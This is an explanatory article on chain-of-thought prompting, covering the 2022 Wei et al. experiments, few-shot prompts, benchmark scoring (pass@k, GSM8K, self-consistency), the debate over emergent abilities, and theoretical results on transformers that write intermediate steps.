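# Chain-of-thought prompting and the category of reasoning models in AI evaluation

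## Language models, few-shot prompts and benchmark scores

Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique for getting a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The user changes only the prompt, not the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique and showed that it helped large models with arithmetic and other multi-step problems. Developers later trained models to write such steps unprompted, and evaluators now commonly sort models into "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" groups.

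The same model can be classed as both a reasoning and a non-reasoning model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 in August 2026. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析*, a Japanese-language profile by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, has three entries for this release, all with 1.6 trillion parameters. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, the "Max" entry scores 23, the "High" entry 21 and the "Non-reasoning" entry 13. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* classes the April release of V4 Pro as a reasoning model at max and high, but not in the non-reasoning entry. The company's *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) describes V4 Pro as a hybrid, which means that the same model can answer with or without reasoning first.

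The same model can score both 23 and 13 on the same tests because of how language models produce text and how testers turn that text into a score.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word or a long number may take several. Artificial Analysis estimates that a million tokens fill roughly 1,500 A4 pages. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may have more than 100,000 entries. A program picks one of them, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop, called next-token generation, continues until the model produces a token that marks the end or the output reaches a length limit. A ten-page derivation takes many more repetitions of the loop than a one-word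 answer.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights (or parameters), the billions or trillions of numbers that make up the trained model. Developers set them in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training consists of fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then training a single final model to imitate more than ten of them. After training, the weights stay fixed, so a user's question does not change them.

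At every turn of the loop, a decoding method picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so in principle the same prompt yields the same text each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T the sampler uses a probability proportional to p^(1/T). For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a sampler at temperature 0.5 squares these numbers and rescales them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature falls towards zero, the top candidate's probability approaches 1, which is why testers call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

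### Prompts and exemplars

The prompt is the text a model receives before it starts generating. It can be just a question, or it can include instructions and worked examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, established the terms the field still uses. A zero-shot prompt gives the model only an instruction in ordinary language. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration of the task, and a few-shot prompt adds several. In the paper's experiments, few-shot prompts typically had between 10 and 100 demonstrations, which was how many fit into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. Later papers call these demonstrations exemplars. In a translation task, an exemplar could be an English sentence followed by its French translation. The prompt then ends with a new English sentence, and the model continues the pattern by translating it.

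Few-shot prompting involves no training. Brown and colleagues contrasted it with fine-tuning, which updates the weights and typically needs thousands of labelled examples for each new task. Few-shot prompting needs a handful, and the same weights can be used for every task.

The prompt can change a benchmark score substantially. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Brown and colleagues measured 64.3% for GPT-3 with no exemplars, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of the same exemplars. Guessing gets about half of these questions right, so the order alone could determine whether GPT-3 scored near chance or close to the best system of its day.

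### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a set of problems with an answer key or some automatic check, and the usual score is the share of problems that the model gets right. With sampling, though, a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the tester has to decide how many attempts count. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used a measure known as pass@k, under which a model solves a problem if at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it they drew n attempts per problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed

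1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. For k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n, the plain share of correct attempts. This is pass@1, and it is what most leaderboards report.

The score depends heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested on 164 short programming problems, solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. The best temperature also depended on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because varied attempts help when only one has to succeed.

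The limit on output length can also decide a result. A model that reaches the limit halfway through its working has usually not given an answer, and it gets no credit for correct steps along the way. A high limit therefore helps a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering much more than it helps one that answers in a single line.

A benchmark score depends on the prompt, decoding settings, number of attempts and token limit as well as the model. On a leaderboard that separates reasoning from non-reasoning models, several of these conditions can differ between the two groups. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis uses zero-shot prompts and generally reports pass@1. It runs non-reasoning models at a temperature of 0 and reasoning models at 0.6, unless the developer recommends another temperature. It caps output at 16,384 tokens for non-reasoning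 models and at the developer's disclosed maximum for reasoning models.

DeepSeek's own tests of V4 differ again. For knowledge and reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* reports a temperature of 1.0 in every mode and a context window (the maximum combined length of prompt and output) of 8,000 tokens for the mode without reasoning, 128,000 for High and 384,000 for Max. For mathematics, DeepSeek used a standard template with an instruction to "reason step by step", but gave the larger V4 model at Max a different template with an instruction to produce a rigorous proof. The report names no separate mathematics template for the mode without reasoning, so that mode apparently also received an instruction to reason in steps.

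Scores can also change when the model and its reasoning mode stay the same. When outside companies host an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), some store the weights at lower numerical precision or use different sampling defaults. Artificial Analysis publishes a separate index of how much accuracy each host loses. Changes to the tests also affect scores. On 17 August 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 at its Max setting one point above a model that had scored 52 on the Intelligence Index. By November, the same release at the same setting stood at 23 because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index with a different set of tests. Raschka, who reproduces the index's figures in a gallery of models, records the date of each download for this reason.

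The scores of 23 and 13 at least come from the same version of the index, and both are for the same weights, run in two configurations. The most obvious difference between the configurations is whether the model reasons, but there may be others.

### GSM8K and the trouble with direct answers

Much of the early work on step-by-step answers used the GSM8K benchmark. OpenAI released it with the paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Human writers wrote the problems and a solution to each in ordinary language. Each solution takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

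In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, and the task is to find how many each person eats. Four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, and one of the three examples they print appears to be among them. Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six, where three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 22, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the number drunk and gets 11, so a model that correctly answered 14 would be marked wrong.

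Language models around 2021 did badly on GSM8K, especially when they had to answer without working through the problem first. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters to write a full solution before its answer, and it solved 20.6% of the problems. The same model solved 5.2% when fine-tuned to give only the final answer.

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, offered at least a partial explanation. Each turn of the generation loop is one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it uses a fixed amount of computation. A model that must answer Beth's problem directly has to get from the question to "6" in about one pass, holding the 8 and the 96 in its internal activity, and it cannot spend longer on a hard problem than on an easy one. If it writes "8 dozen" first, it gets further passes and can read the 8 back from the text. The same limit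 showed up in plain arithmetic, where GPT-3, given a few-shot prompt, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits.

Writing out the steps did not solve the problem at the time. Cobbe and colleagues observed that a model generating text token by token could not correct its own mistakes, so one early error could spoil the rest of the solution. Accuracy improved only slowly with model size. A rough extrapolation from their fine-tuned models, which did write out solutions, suggested that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3 has.

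### Work on intermediate steps before 2022

The idea of having a model write out its working is older than GSM8K. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written rationale that leads to the answer. Some came from practice material for graduate admission tests, and crowdworkers wrote the rest. They then built a purpose-built model that generated a small program from 22 operations, such as adding, dividing or copying a number. Running the program produced the rationale and then the chosen option.

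Their model answered 36.4% of the test questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. The standard neural networks trained for comparison also learned to produce rationales but scored no better than chance. Producing text that looked like a solution was evidently not enough, because the networks of 2017 could not do the arithmetic in it. Even the purpose-built model mostly succeeded on problems that needed only one or two operations, and it required a large collection of rationales, a special architecture and training from scratch.

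Cobbe and colleagues started from a pretrained model, so they did not need a special architecture, but they still had to fine-tune it on thousands of human-written solutions. They also added a calculator that took over whenever the model wrote an arithmetic expression in a certain format. Their main proposal was a second model, the verifier. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the mark. At test time, the first model generated 100 solutions to a new problem and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that generated one solution per problem. Sampling more solutions improved results up to about 400 per problem. Beyond that, results got worse, probably because a larger pool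 was more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly.

Nye and colleagues came closest to prompting. They had models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 make 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, and then the answer, 86. They fine-tuned models on 100,000 such sums, with numbers of up to eight digits. Models above a certain size learned to add this way and could partly extend the method to nine- and ten-digit numbers. Models trained on the same sums without a scratchpad failed even at the largest size tested.

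Most, but not all, of these results depended on fine-tuning. Nye and colleagues also gave a pretrained model of 137 billion parameters a prompt with four examples of evaluating a polynomial, without changing its weights. The model evaluated 8.8% of new polynomials correctly when the examples showed only answers, and 20.1% when they showed each term worked out separately. In a similar few-shot test on predicting the output of short computer programs, accuracy rose from 11% to 26.5%, although the researchers had to relax the scoring rule because the model kept using the wrong variable name for its final result.

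This was already, in substance, prompting with worked steps, but it still required a notation that the researchers designed for each kind of task, and tasks that an exact procedure could solve. Word problems like Beth's have no such procedure, since part of the difficulty is working out which sums to do. Training on written solutions could handle them, but Wei and colleagues pointed out that good rationales are costly to produce in large numbers. They instead wrote a few solutions in everyday language and put them in the prompt, without any training.

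## The 2022 chain-of-thought prompting experiments

Wei and colleagues at Google Research explained their method with two word problems. In the first, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, so he now has 11. This problem is the exemplar, and the prompt includes its answer. In the second, which the model has to answer, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

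A standard few-shot prompt gives Roger's problem followed by only the answer, 11. With this prompt, the model answers the cafeteria question with 27. The chain-of-thought prompt changes only the example's answer, which now explains that Roger started with 5 balls, that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. With this prompt, the model writes that the cafeteria had 23 − 20 = 3 apples left and then 3 + 6 = 9, and gives the correct answer, 9.

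In a standard prompt, each exemplar is an (input, output) pair. In a chain-of-thought prompt, each is an (input, chain of thought, output) triple, where the chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps in natural language that leads to the output. The model continues the pattern of the exemplars, which show the working before the answer, without any instruction to reason. Wei and colleagues chose the new term "chain of thought" over "solution" or "explanation" partly because explanations usually come after an answer.

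### Models, exemplars and tasks

The experiments covered five families of models. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in four sizes, which Wei and colleagues presumed to range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA came in five sizes of up to 137 billion parameters, and its PaLM came in three sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion. The experiments also included Google's UL2, with 20 billion parameters, and Codex, OpenAI's model for code. All the models used greedy decoding and gave one answer per question.

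One of the researchers wrote eight exemplars by hand, without testing different versions to see which scored best. The group used these eight for four arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K. For the fifth, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions that Ling and colleagues collected in 2017, the group took four exemplars and their solutions from the training set.

Five more benchmarks tested commonsense reasoning. In one, the task is to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, which requires knowing, for example, that a certain footballer does not play baseball. In another, the task is to turn a request such as "bring me something salty" into a list of actions for a robot. The experiments also included two new symbolic tasks. One is to join the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". The other is to determine whether a coin is still heads up after some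 people flip it and others do not.

### Scores with and without steps

These are some of the GSM8K scores that Wei and colleagues reported, as percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Parameters | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
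| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |

The largest PaLM and GPT-3 models solved about three times as many problems when the examples in the prompt included reasoning steps. PaLM solved 56.9%, slightly above the previous best of 55%, which Cobbe and colleagues had reached with a fine-tuned GPT-3 and a verifier. PaLM is about three times the size of GPT-3, but it solved only 17.9% with a standard prompt, so size alone would not have been enough to beat the previous best.

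Chain-of-thought prompting made the smallest models less accurate. GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, and from 8.6% to 3.6% on ASDiv, an easier set of word problems. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought. Some repeated themselves or never reached a final answer that the scoring program could read, so part of the drop may have come from failing to finish in the right format.

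The gains were largest on problems that need several steps. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, the accuracy of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters rose from 33.8% to 91.7%. On a set whose problems need a single operation, the same model's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.8%, and the largest PaLM's stayed at 94.1%. There was little left to gain on these easy problems, and a one-step problem has no intermediate results to write down.

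Results on the commonsense tasks were more mixed. The largest PaLM model improved from 80.5% to 95.4% on the sports questions, where an unaided sports enthusiast scored 84%. On CommonsenseQA, which mostly tests background knowledge, PaLM gained less than two points and the largest GPT-3 model lost six.

The symbolic tasks produced the widest gaps. LaMDA 137B joined the last letters of two-word names correctly 5.8% of the time with a standard prompt and 77.5% when the prompt included reasoning steps. PaLM 540B came close to 100% with steps. It also partly extended the procedure to names longer than any in the prompt, with 94.8% correct on three words and 63.0% on four, where standard prompting failed. Wei and colleagues called these "toy tasks" because the exemplars show the whole procedure and the model only has to repeat it with new letters. Small models still could not do this reliably.

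### Three simpler explanations

A chain of thought adds an equation, makes the output longer, and brings relevant facts into the text. Any of these might explain the gain, even if the sequence of steps doesn't matter. Wei and colleagues tested each possibility with an ablation, an experiment that removes or alters one part of a method to see whether the effect remains. The figures below are for LaMDA 137B, which solved 6.5% of GSM8K without steps and 14.3% with them. PaLM 540B showed a similar pattern.

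One experiment tested whether an equation alone could replace the full chain of thought, using exemplars that gave only an equation before the answer. With these, LaMDA solved 5.4% of GSM8K, no better than with the standard prompt. On easier benchmarks, the equation provided most of the benefit. LaMDA solved 40.1% of ASDiv with the standard prompt, 45.9% with equations and 46.6% with full chains. The words seem to matter when a problem is too complicated to translate directly into an equation.

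"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" compares equation-only and full-chain exemplars on a problem in which Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table-tennis game and 25% more in the next 20. With equation-only exemplars, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points. With full-chain exemplars, it correctly worked out 5 points for the second period and 9 in total. The comparison is less clean than it looks, because the wrong equation also equals 9, and LaMDA got the wrong answer only by making an arithmetic error.

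The second ablation tested whether extra computation explains the gain. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, so a longer output might help regardless of its content. Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. LaMDA solved 6.4% of GSM8K this way and joined 7.2% of the names correctly, about the same as with no steps. Extra tokens alone therefore did not help, at least in a model not trained to use them. Later experiments with filler tokens have made that qualification important. The row of dots was probably also shorter than a written chain.

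A final experiment tested whether the steps work only by helping the model retrieve relevant knowledge, in which case their position should not matter much. With exemplars that placed the chain of thought after the answer, LaMDA solved 6.1% of GSM8K and none of the name problems. A model cannot use steps it writes after its answer, so this result suggests that the answer depends on the text before it.

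### Different writers, and the chains themselves

The order of exemplars alone can change a score so much that the gain from one person's eight exemplars might have been luck. Two more of the researchers independently wrote chains of thought for the same problems. LaMDA solved 15.5% of GSM8K with one set and 17.6% with the other, compared with 14.3% with the original. It solved 11.1% with a deliberately terse version, and between 12.6% and 12.7% with three random sets of exemplars from GSM8K's training data, which had solutions written by crowdworkers. All of these scores are well above the 6.5% for standard prompting.

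On other tasks, the results depended more on who wrote the exemplars. On the coin problem, the three writers' exemplars scored 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4%, against 49.0% for standard prompting. In a preliminary test on reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers failed to write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. A score "with chain of thought" therefore applies to one particular set of written steps, and another writer's steps might have scored much higher or lower.

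Wei and colleagues also read 100 of LaMDA's chains of thought for GSM8K, half from correct answers and half from wrong ones. Nearly all of the 50 chains behind correct answers were sound. The main text reports two that reached the answer by coincidence, while the appendix reports one. In that one, the problem was to find how many of 36 penguins remained after a third went swimming and another third went into a cave. The model calculated that each group had 12 penguins and answered 12, without subtracting the two groups from 36. Such coincidences are rare when the answer can be any number, but Wei and colleagues noted that they were much more likely on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

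Of the 50 chains behind wrong answers, 46% were almost right. Their only flaw was a miscalculation (8%), a misplaced number (16%) or one missing step (22%). The other 54% reflected a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent. Passing the model's equations to an external calculator raised its score by only about three points, so poor arithmetic was not the main obstacle.

The paper's broadest claim is that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound" on what a model can do, so a low score may mean that the tester used the wrong prompt. Wei and colleagues suggested that a chain of thought gives some insight into how a model may have reached its answer, but said that how to fully explain the underlying computation was an open question. They also left open whether the network is actually "reasoning", and stressed that the chain is not guaranteed to be correct.

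### "Let's think step by step"

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that one sentence could be enough to get a model to write steps without any exemplars, which Wei and colleagues had not tested. Kojima and colleagues put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. They then sent the question and the generated text back to the model with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and took the first number that followed.

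On MultiArith, text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, solved 17.7% of the problems without the added sentence and 78.7% with it. On GSM8K, the same change took its accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight solved examples with written steps produced higher accuracy, at 93.0% and 48.7%. With eight examples that gave only answers, accuracy was much lower than with the instruction, at 33.8% and 15.6%.

The effect depended heavily on the wording of the added sentence. On MultiArith, the model scored 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", 57.5% with "Let's think" and 45.7% with "The answer is after the proof". Sentences that discouraged thought or had nothing to do with it left the score near or below the 17.7% baseline for the question alone. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. Worked examples from the wrong kind of task helped only a little. When Kojima and colleagues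 gave the model worked commonsense questions before testing it on MultiArith, it scored 27.0%.

Reasoning step by step did not help with commonsense questions, where the model sometimes gave reasons for several options without choosing one. In arithmetic, it sometimes kept calculating after reaching the correct answer. For a restaurant meal with 7 adults at $5 each and 8 children who eat free, it calculated a price of $35, then added the 8 children and answered $43.

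These experiments also show how easily a scoring procedure can create an apparent gain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy appeared to rise from 12.7% to 54.8% when the model reasoned in steps. The 12.7% score is far below chance, presumably because the scoring program could not read many of the model's direct answers. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer with the plain phrase "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them. The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K hardly changed under the same check.

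### Taking a vote among several chains

Greedy decoding commits the model to a single chain, and one early mistake can spoil it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, instead sampled many chains for the same question and took the most common final answer. They called this self-consistency. If a₁, …, aₘ are the final answers of m sampled chains, the method returns the answer a with the largest value of

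Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if chain i ended in a and 0 otherwise. The chains themselves do not count towards the vote.

In one example, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. PaLM's greedy answer was 60 − 20 = 40, which overlooks the last 15 miles. One sampled chain calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. If a third sample repeated the greedy mistake, the vote would be two to one for 25, the correct answer. The method relies on correct chains agreeing more often than wrong ones, since mistakes can lead to many different answers.

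Voting across 40 sampled chains per question raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, Codex's from 60.1% to 78.0%, and that of UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, from 4.1% to 7.3%. (The starting scores differ slightly from those in the earlier paper.) Voting across 40 orderings of the exemplars, each with greedy decoding, raised LaMDA's score only from 17.1% to 19.2%, while 40 sampled chains raised it to 27.7%. Most of the benefit evidently came from varying the chains rather than the prompts.

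The vote produces one answer without using the answer key or a trained verifier, whereas pass@k gives credit if any attempt is correct. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters, and 40 chains take about 40 times as much computation as one. Wang and colleagues recommended starting with 5 or 10 chains, which brings most of the gain with less computation.

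On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 84.8% with a standard prompt, 79.1% with a single chain and 86.3% with a vote across 40 chains. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that voting makes chains useful even where a single chain lowers accuracy. But the standard prompt got only one attempt, so much of the vote's advantage over it may come from extra inference compute, the computation spent on answering. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes voting as a standard component of the best reasoning systems.

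### Does the benefit appear only in large models?

Wei and colleagues described chain-of-thought prompting as an "emergent ability of model scale" that yields gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. A prompting technique counts as emergent if it has no effect, or does harm, until the model is large enough. The idea spread quickly. By December 2022, the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) had listed reasoning as a seemingly emergent ability and suggested that work on general reasoning should favour large models.

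The figure of 100 billion does not fit the original results well. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model from 9.6% to 29.9% on GSM8K and from 7.3% to 73.7% on MultiArith. Even the 8-billion-parameter model improved on MultiArith, from 4.2% to 15.8%. Wei, Tay and colleagues listed the effect at 68 billion parameters for word problems. The results also cover only three sizes of PaLM, which is too few to locate a threshold between 8 and 62 billion parameters. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) raises the same difficulty for studies of emergence in general.

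The GPT-3 models tested by Wei and colleagues differ in training as well as size. The three small models belong to an older "001" series, while the largest is text-davinci-002, which OpenAI fine-tuned on newer data. Kojima and colleagues tested both versions of the largest model on MultiArith, using exemplars with reasoning steps. Within the 001 series, the score rose from 3.8% for the second-largest model to 36.8% for the largest, and it reached 93.0% with text-davinci-002, which is presumably the same size as the largest 001 model. More than half of the apparent gain from scale therefore came from a change in training. With "Let's think step by step" and no exemplars, the original GPT-3 scored 19.0%, text-davinci-001 47.8% and text-davinci-002 78.7%, all at roughly the same size.

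Wei, Tay and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed and may fall with better data or training methods. They cited 14 tasks on which PaLM 62B performed above chance while the larger LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B did not.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) raised a more fundamental objection, arguing that sharp jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric and not from a sudden change in the model. GSM8K can illustrate the point, because it gives no credit for a partly correct solution. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability rises from 60% to 75% to 90% across three sizes of model, the share of problems solved goes from 8% to 24% to 59%. The second increase is more than twice the first, although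 the probability of getting each step right rose by 15 percentage points both times.

Wei, Tay and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier and found it incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where answers can't be partly correct. Later work has mostly supported them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) related test performance to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Performance on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) took models that differed only in their random starting point and trained them to add numbers. Their results fell into two clusters, good and bad, even on a continuous measure of error. The review *Understanding AI from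 the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) tests chain-of-thought prompting most directly, though none of these replies is mainly about it. The paper combines results from many families of models, fitting one curve to their scores with ordinary prompts and another to their scores with chain-of-thought prompts. It then uses the curves to forecast larger models' scores. The forecasts were fairly accurate, and they also showed that chain of thought gains much more from scale than self-consistency does.

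This evidence supports a weaker version of the original claim. Larger models benefit more from writing out steps, and very small models from 2022 often did worse when they wrote them out. But the necessary size depends on how developers trained the model, with no fixed threshold at 100 billion parameters, and the benefit is predictable enough that it hardly meets the definition of emergence.

### One set of weights, two prompts

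The dispute over scale is hard to settle because the models being compared differ in training as well as size. Wei and colleagues' main comparison avoids this problem by using one model. PaLM 540B scored 17.9% on GSM8K with standard prompting and 56.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, using the same weights, test questions, eight exemplar problems and greedy decoding. The researchers changed only the text of the exemplars' answers, although the model wrote more tokens with chain-of-thought prompting, so inference compute was not equal.

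"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" used prompting without fine-tuning any model. Developers only later used reinforcement learning to train models to write long reasoning traces without being prompted to. In 2022, "chain of thought" therefore described a prompt rather than a kind of model. Classifying PaLM as "reasoning" or "non-reasoning" would have made no sense, since a tester could switch between its standard and chain-of-thought scores by rewriting the eight example answers in the prompt.

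## What the written steps contribute to the answer

When a model writes a chain of thought and then answers correctly, the written steps may have played different roles. They may have added computation, because the model can read an intermediate result back and build on it. They may have steered the model towards a familiar form of solution, like the worked answers in its training data. Or the network may have reached the answer internally, with the steps only reporting that computation, accurately or not. More than one of these can be true at once, and a reasoning trace is evidence of something different in each case.

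### Fixed depth and the coin-flip task

GPT-3, PaLM and nearly all later language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, which every layer updates. A layer can update a token using information from earlier tokens, an operation called attention, but only information that the layer below has already computed. The number of layers therefore roughly limits how many operations can run in sequence, each using the result of the one before. A longer prompt adds more tokens, which are processed in parallel, but does not add layers.

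Writing a token gets around this limit because the result from the last layer becomes an input to the first layer on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. With T written tokens, the model can do roughly T times as many operations in sequence.

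The coin-flip task from the 2022 experiments is a small example. A coin starts heads up, and five people in turn either flip it or leave it alone. Let xᵢ be 1 if person i flips the coin and 0 otherwise, and let sᵢ be 0 for heads and 1 for tails. Then s₀ = 0 and

sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 2.

If a coin starts heads up and the first, third and fourth of five people flip it, it shows tails, tails, heads, tails and tails after the five turns. A model that writes down these states needs only the last state and the next person's action at each step, however long the list is. If it answers directly, it has to combine all the actions in one pass through its layers.

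A transformer can take a shortcut, though, because the final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, and it can count flips at all positions at once. Li and colleagues point out that a fixed number of layers is enough for this if the network's internal numbers have enough digits to hold the count. With a fixed number of digits, the shortcut fails once the list is long enough.

A stricter example is to determine whether five cups in a row end up where they started after a list of rearrangements. Counting does not help because the order of the moves matters. Mathematicians call this the word problem for the permutation group S₅, and complexity theorists widely believe that no method of fixed depth can solve it for arbitrarily long lists.

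### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of steps it writes. Their first theorem covers finite-state machines, devices that read an input one symbol at a time and are always in one of a fixed number of states. The coin and the cups are both examples. For any such machine, some transformer can read an input of n symbols and determine in n + 1 written steps whether the machine accepts it. Each written token names the machine's current state, the next pass looks up that state and the next symbol, and the last token gives the answer.

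The second theorem extends this to Turing machines, the standard model of a general computer. If a Turing machine takes t(n) steps on inputs of length n, where t is at most a polynomial, a transformer can simulate it with one written token per step, plus tokens for the output. Each token records what the machine changed on its tape, and attention reconstructs the tape's contents from these records. With an upper bound that Merrill and Sabharwal also proved, this gives

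TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

where CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer solves with t(n) written steps, TIME refers to a Turing machine's running time and SPACE to its memory. For different numbers of steps, the results are as follows:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve |
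| About log n | At most problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| About n | All finite-state tasks, and anything a Turing machine does in time proportional to n |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which a Turing machine solves in polynomial time |

The constructions behind the two theorems assume an idealised transformer. Its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the total text length, its attention gives equal weight to every token it selects, and it uses a slightly generalised form of the normalisation found in real models. The Turing machine construction also requires that no position can attend to itself.

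Li and colleagues assumed fixed precision instead, which is closer to the 16- or 32-bit numbers in real systems. Without written steps, or with only about log n of them, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class smaller than TC⁰ that excludes even the coin task for long lists. With T(n) steps, for any polynomial T, it can solve every problem that a circuit of T(n) logic gates can. Each written token gives the output of one gate, and attention fetches that gate's two inputs. In this theorem, the list of numbers for each token can grow with log n, and the transformer can be different for each input length. A number of steps proportional to n is therefore enough for the cups. Without steps, no fixed-depth transformer can solve them, even with precision that grows with log n, provided that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe.

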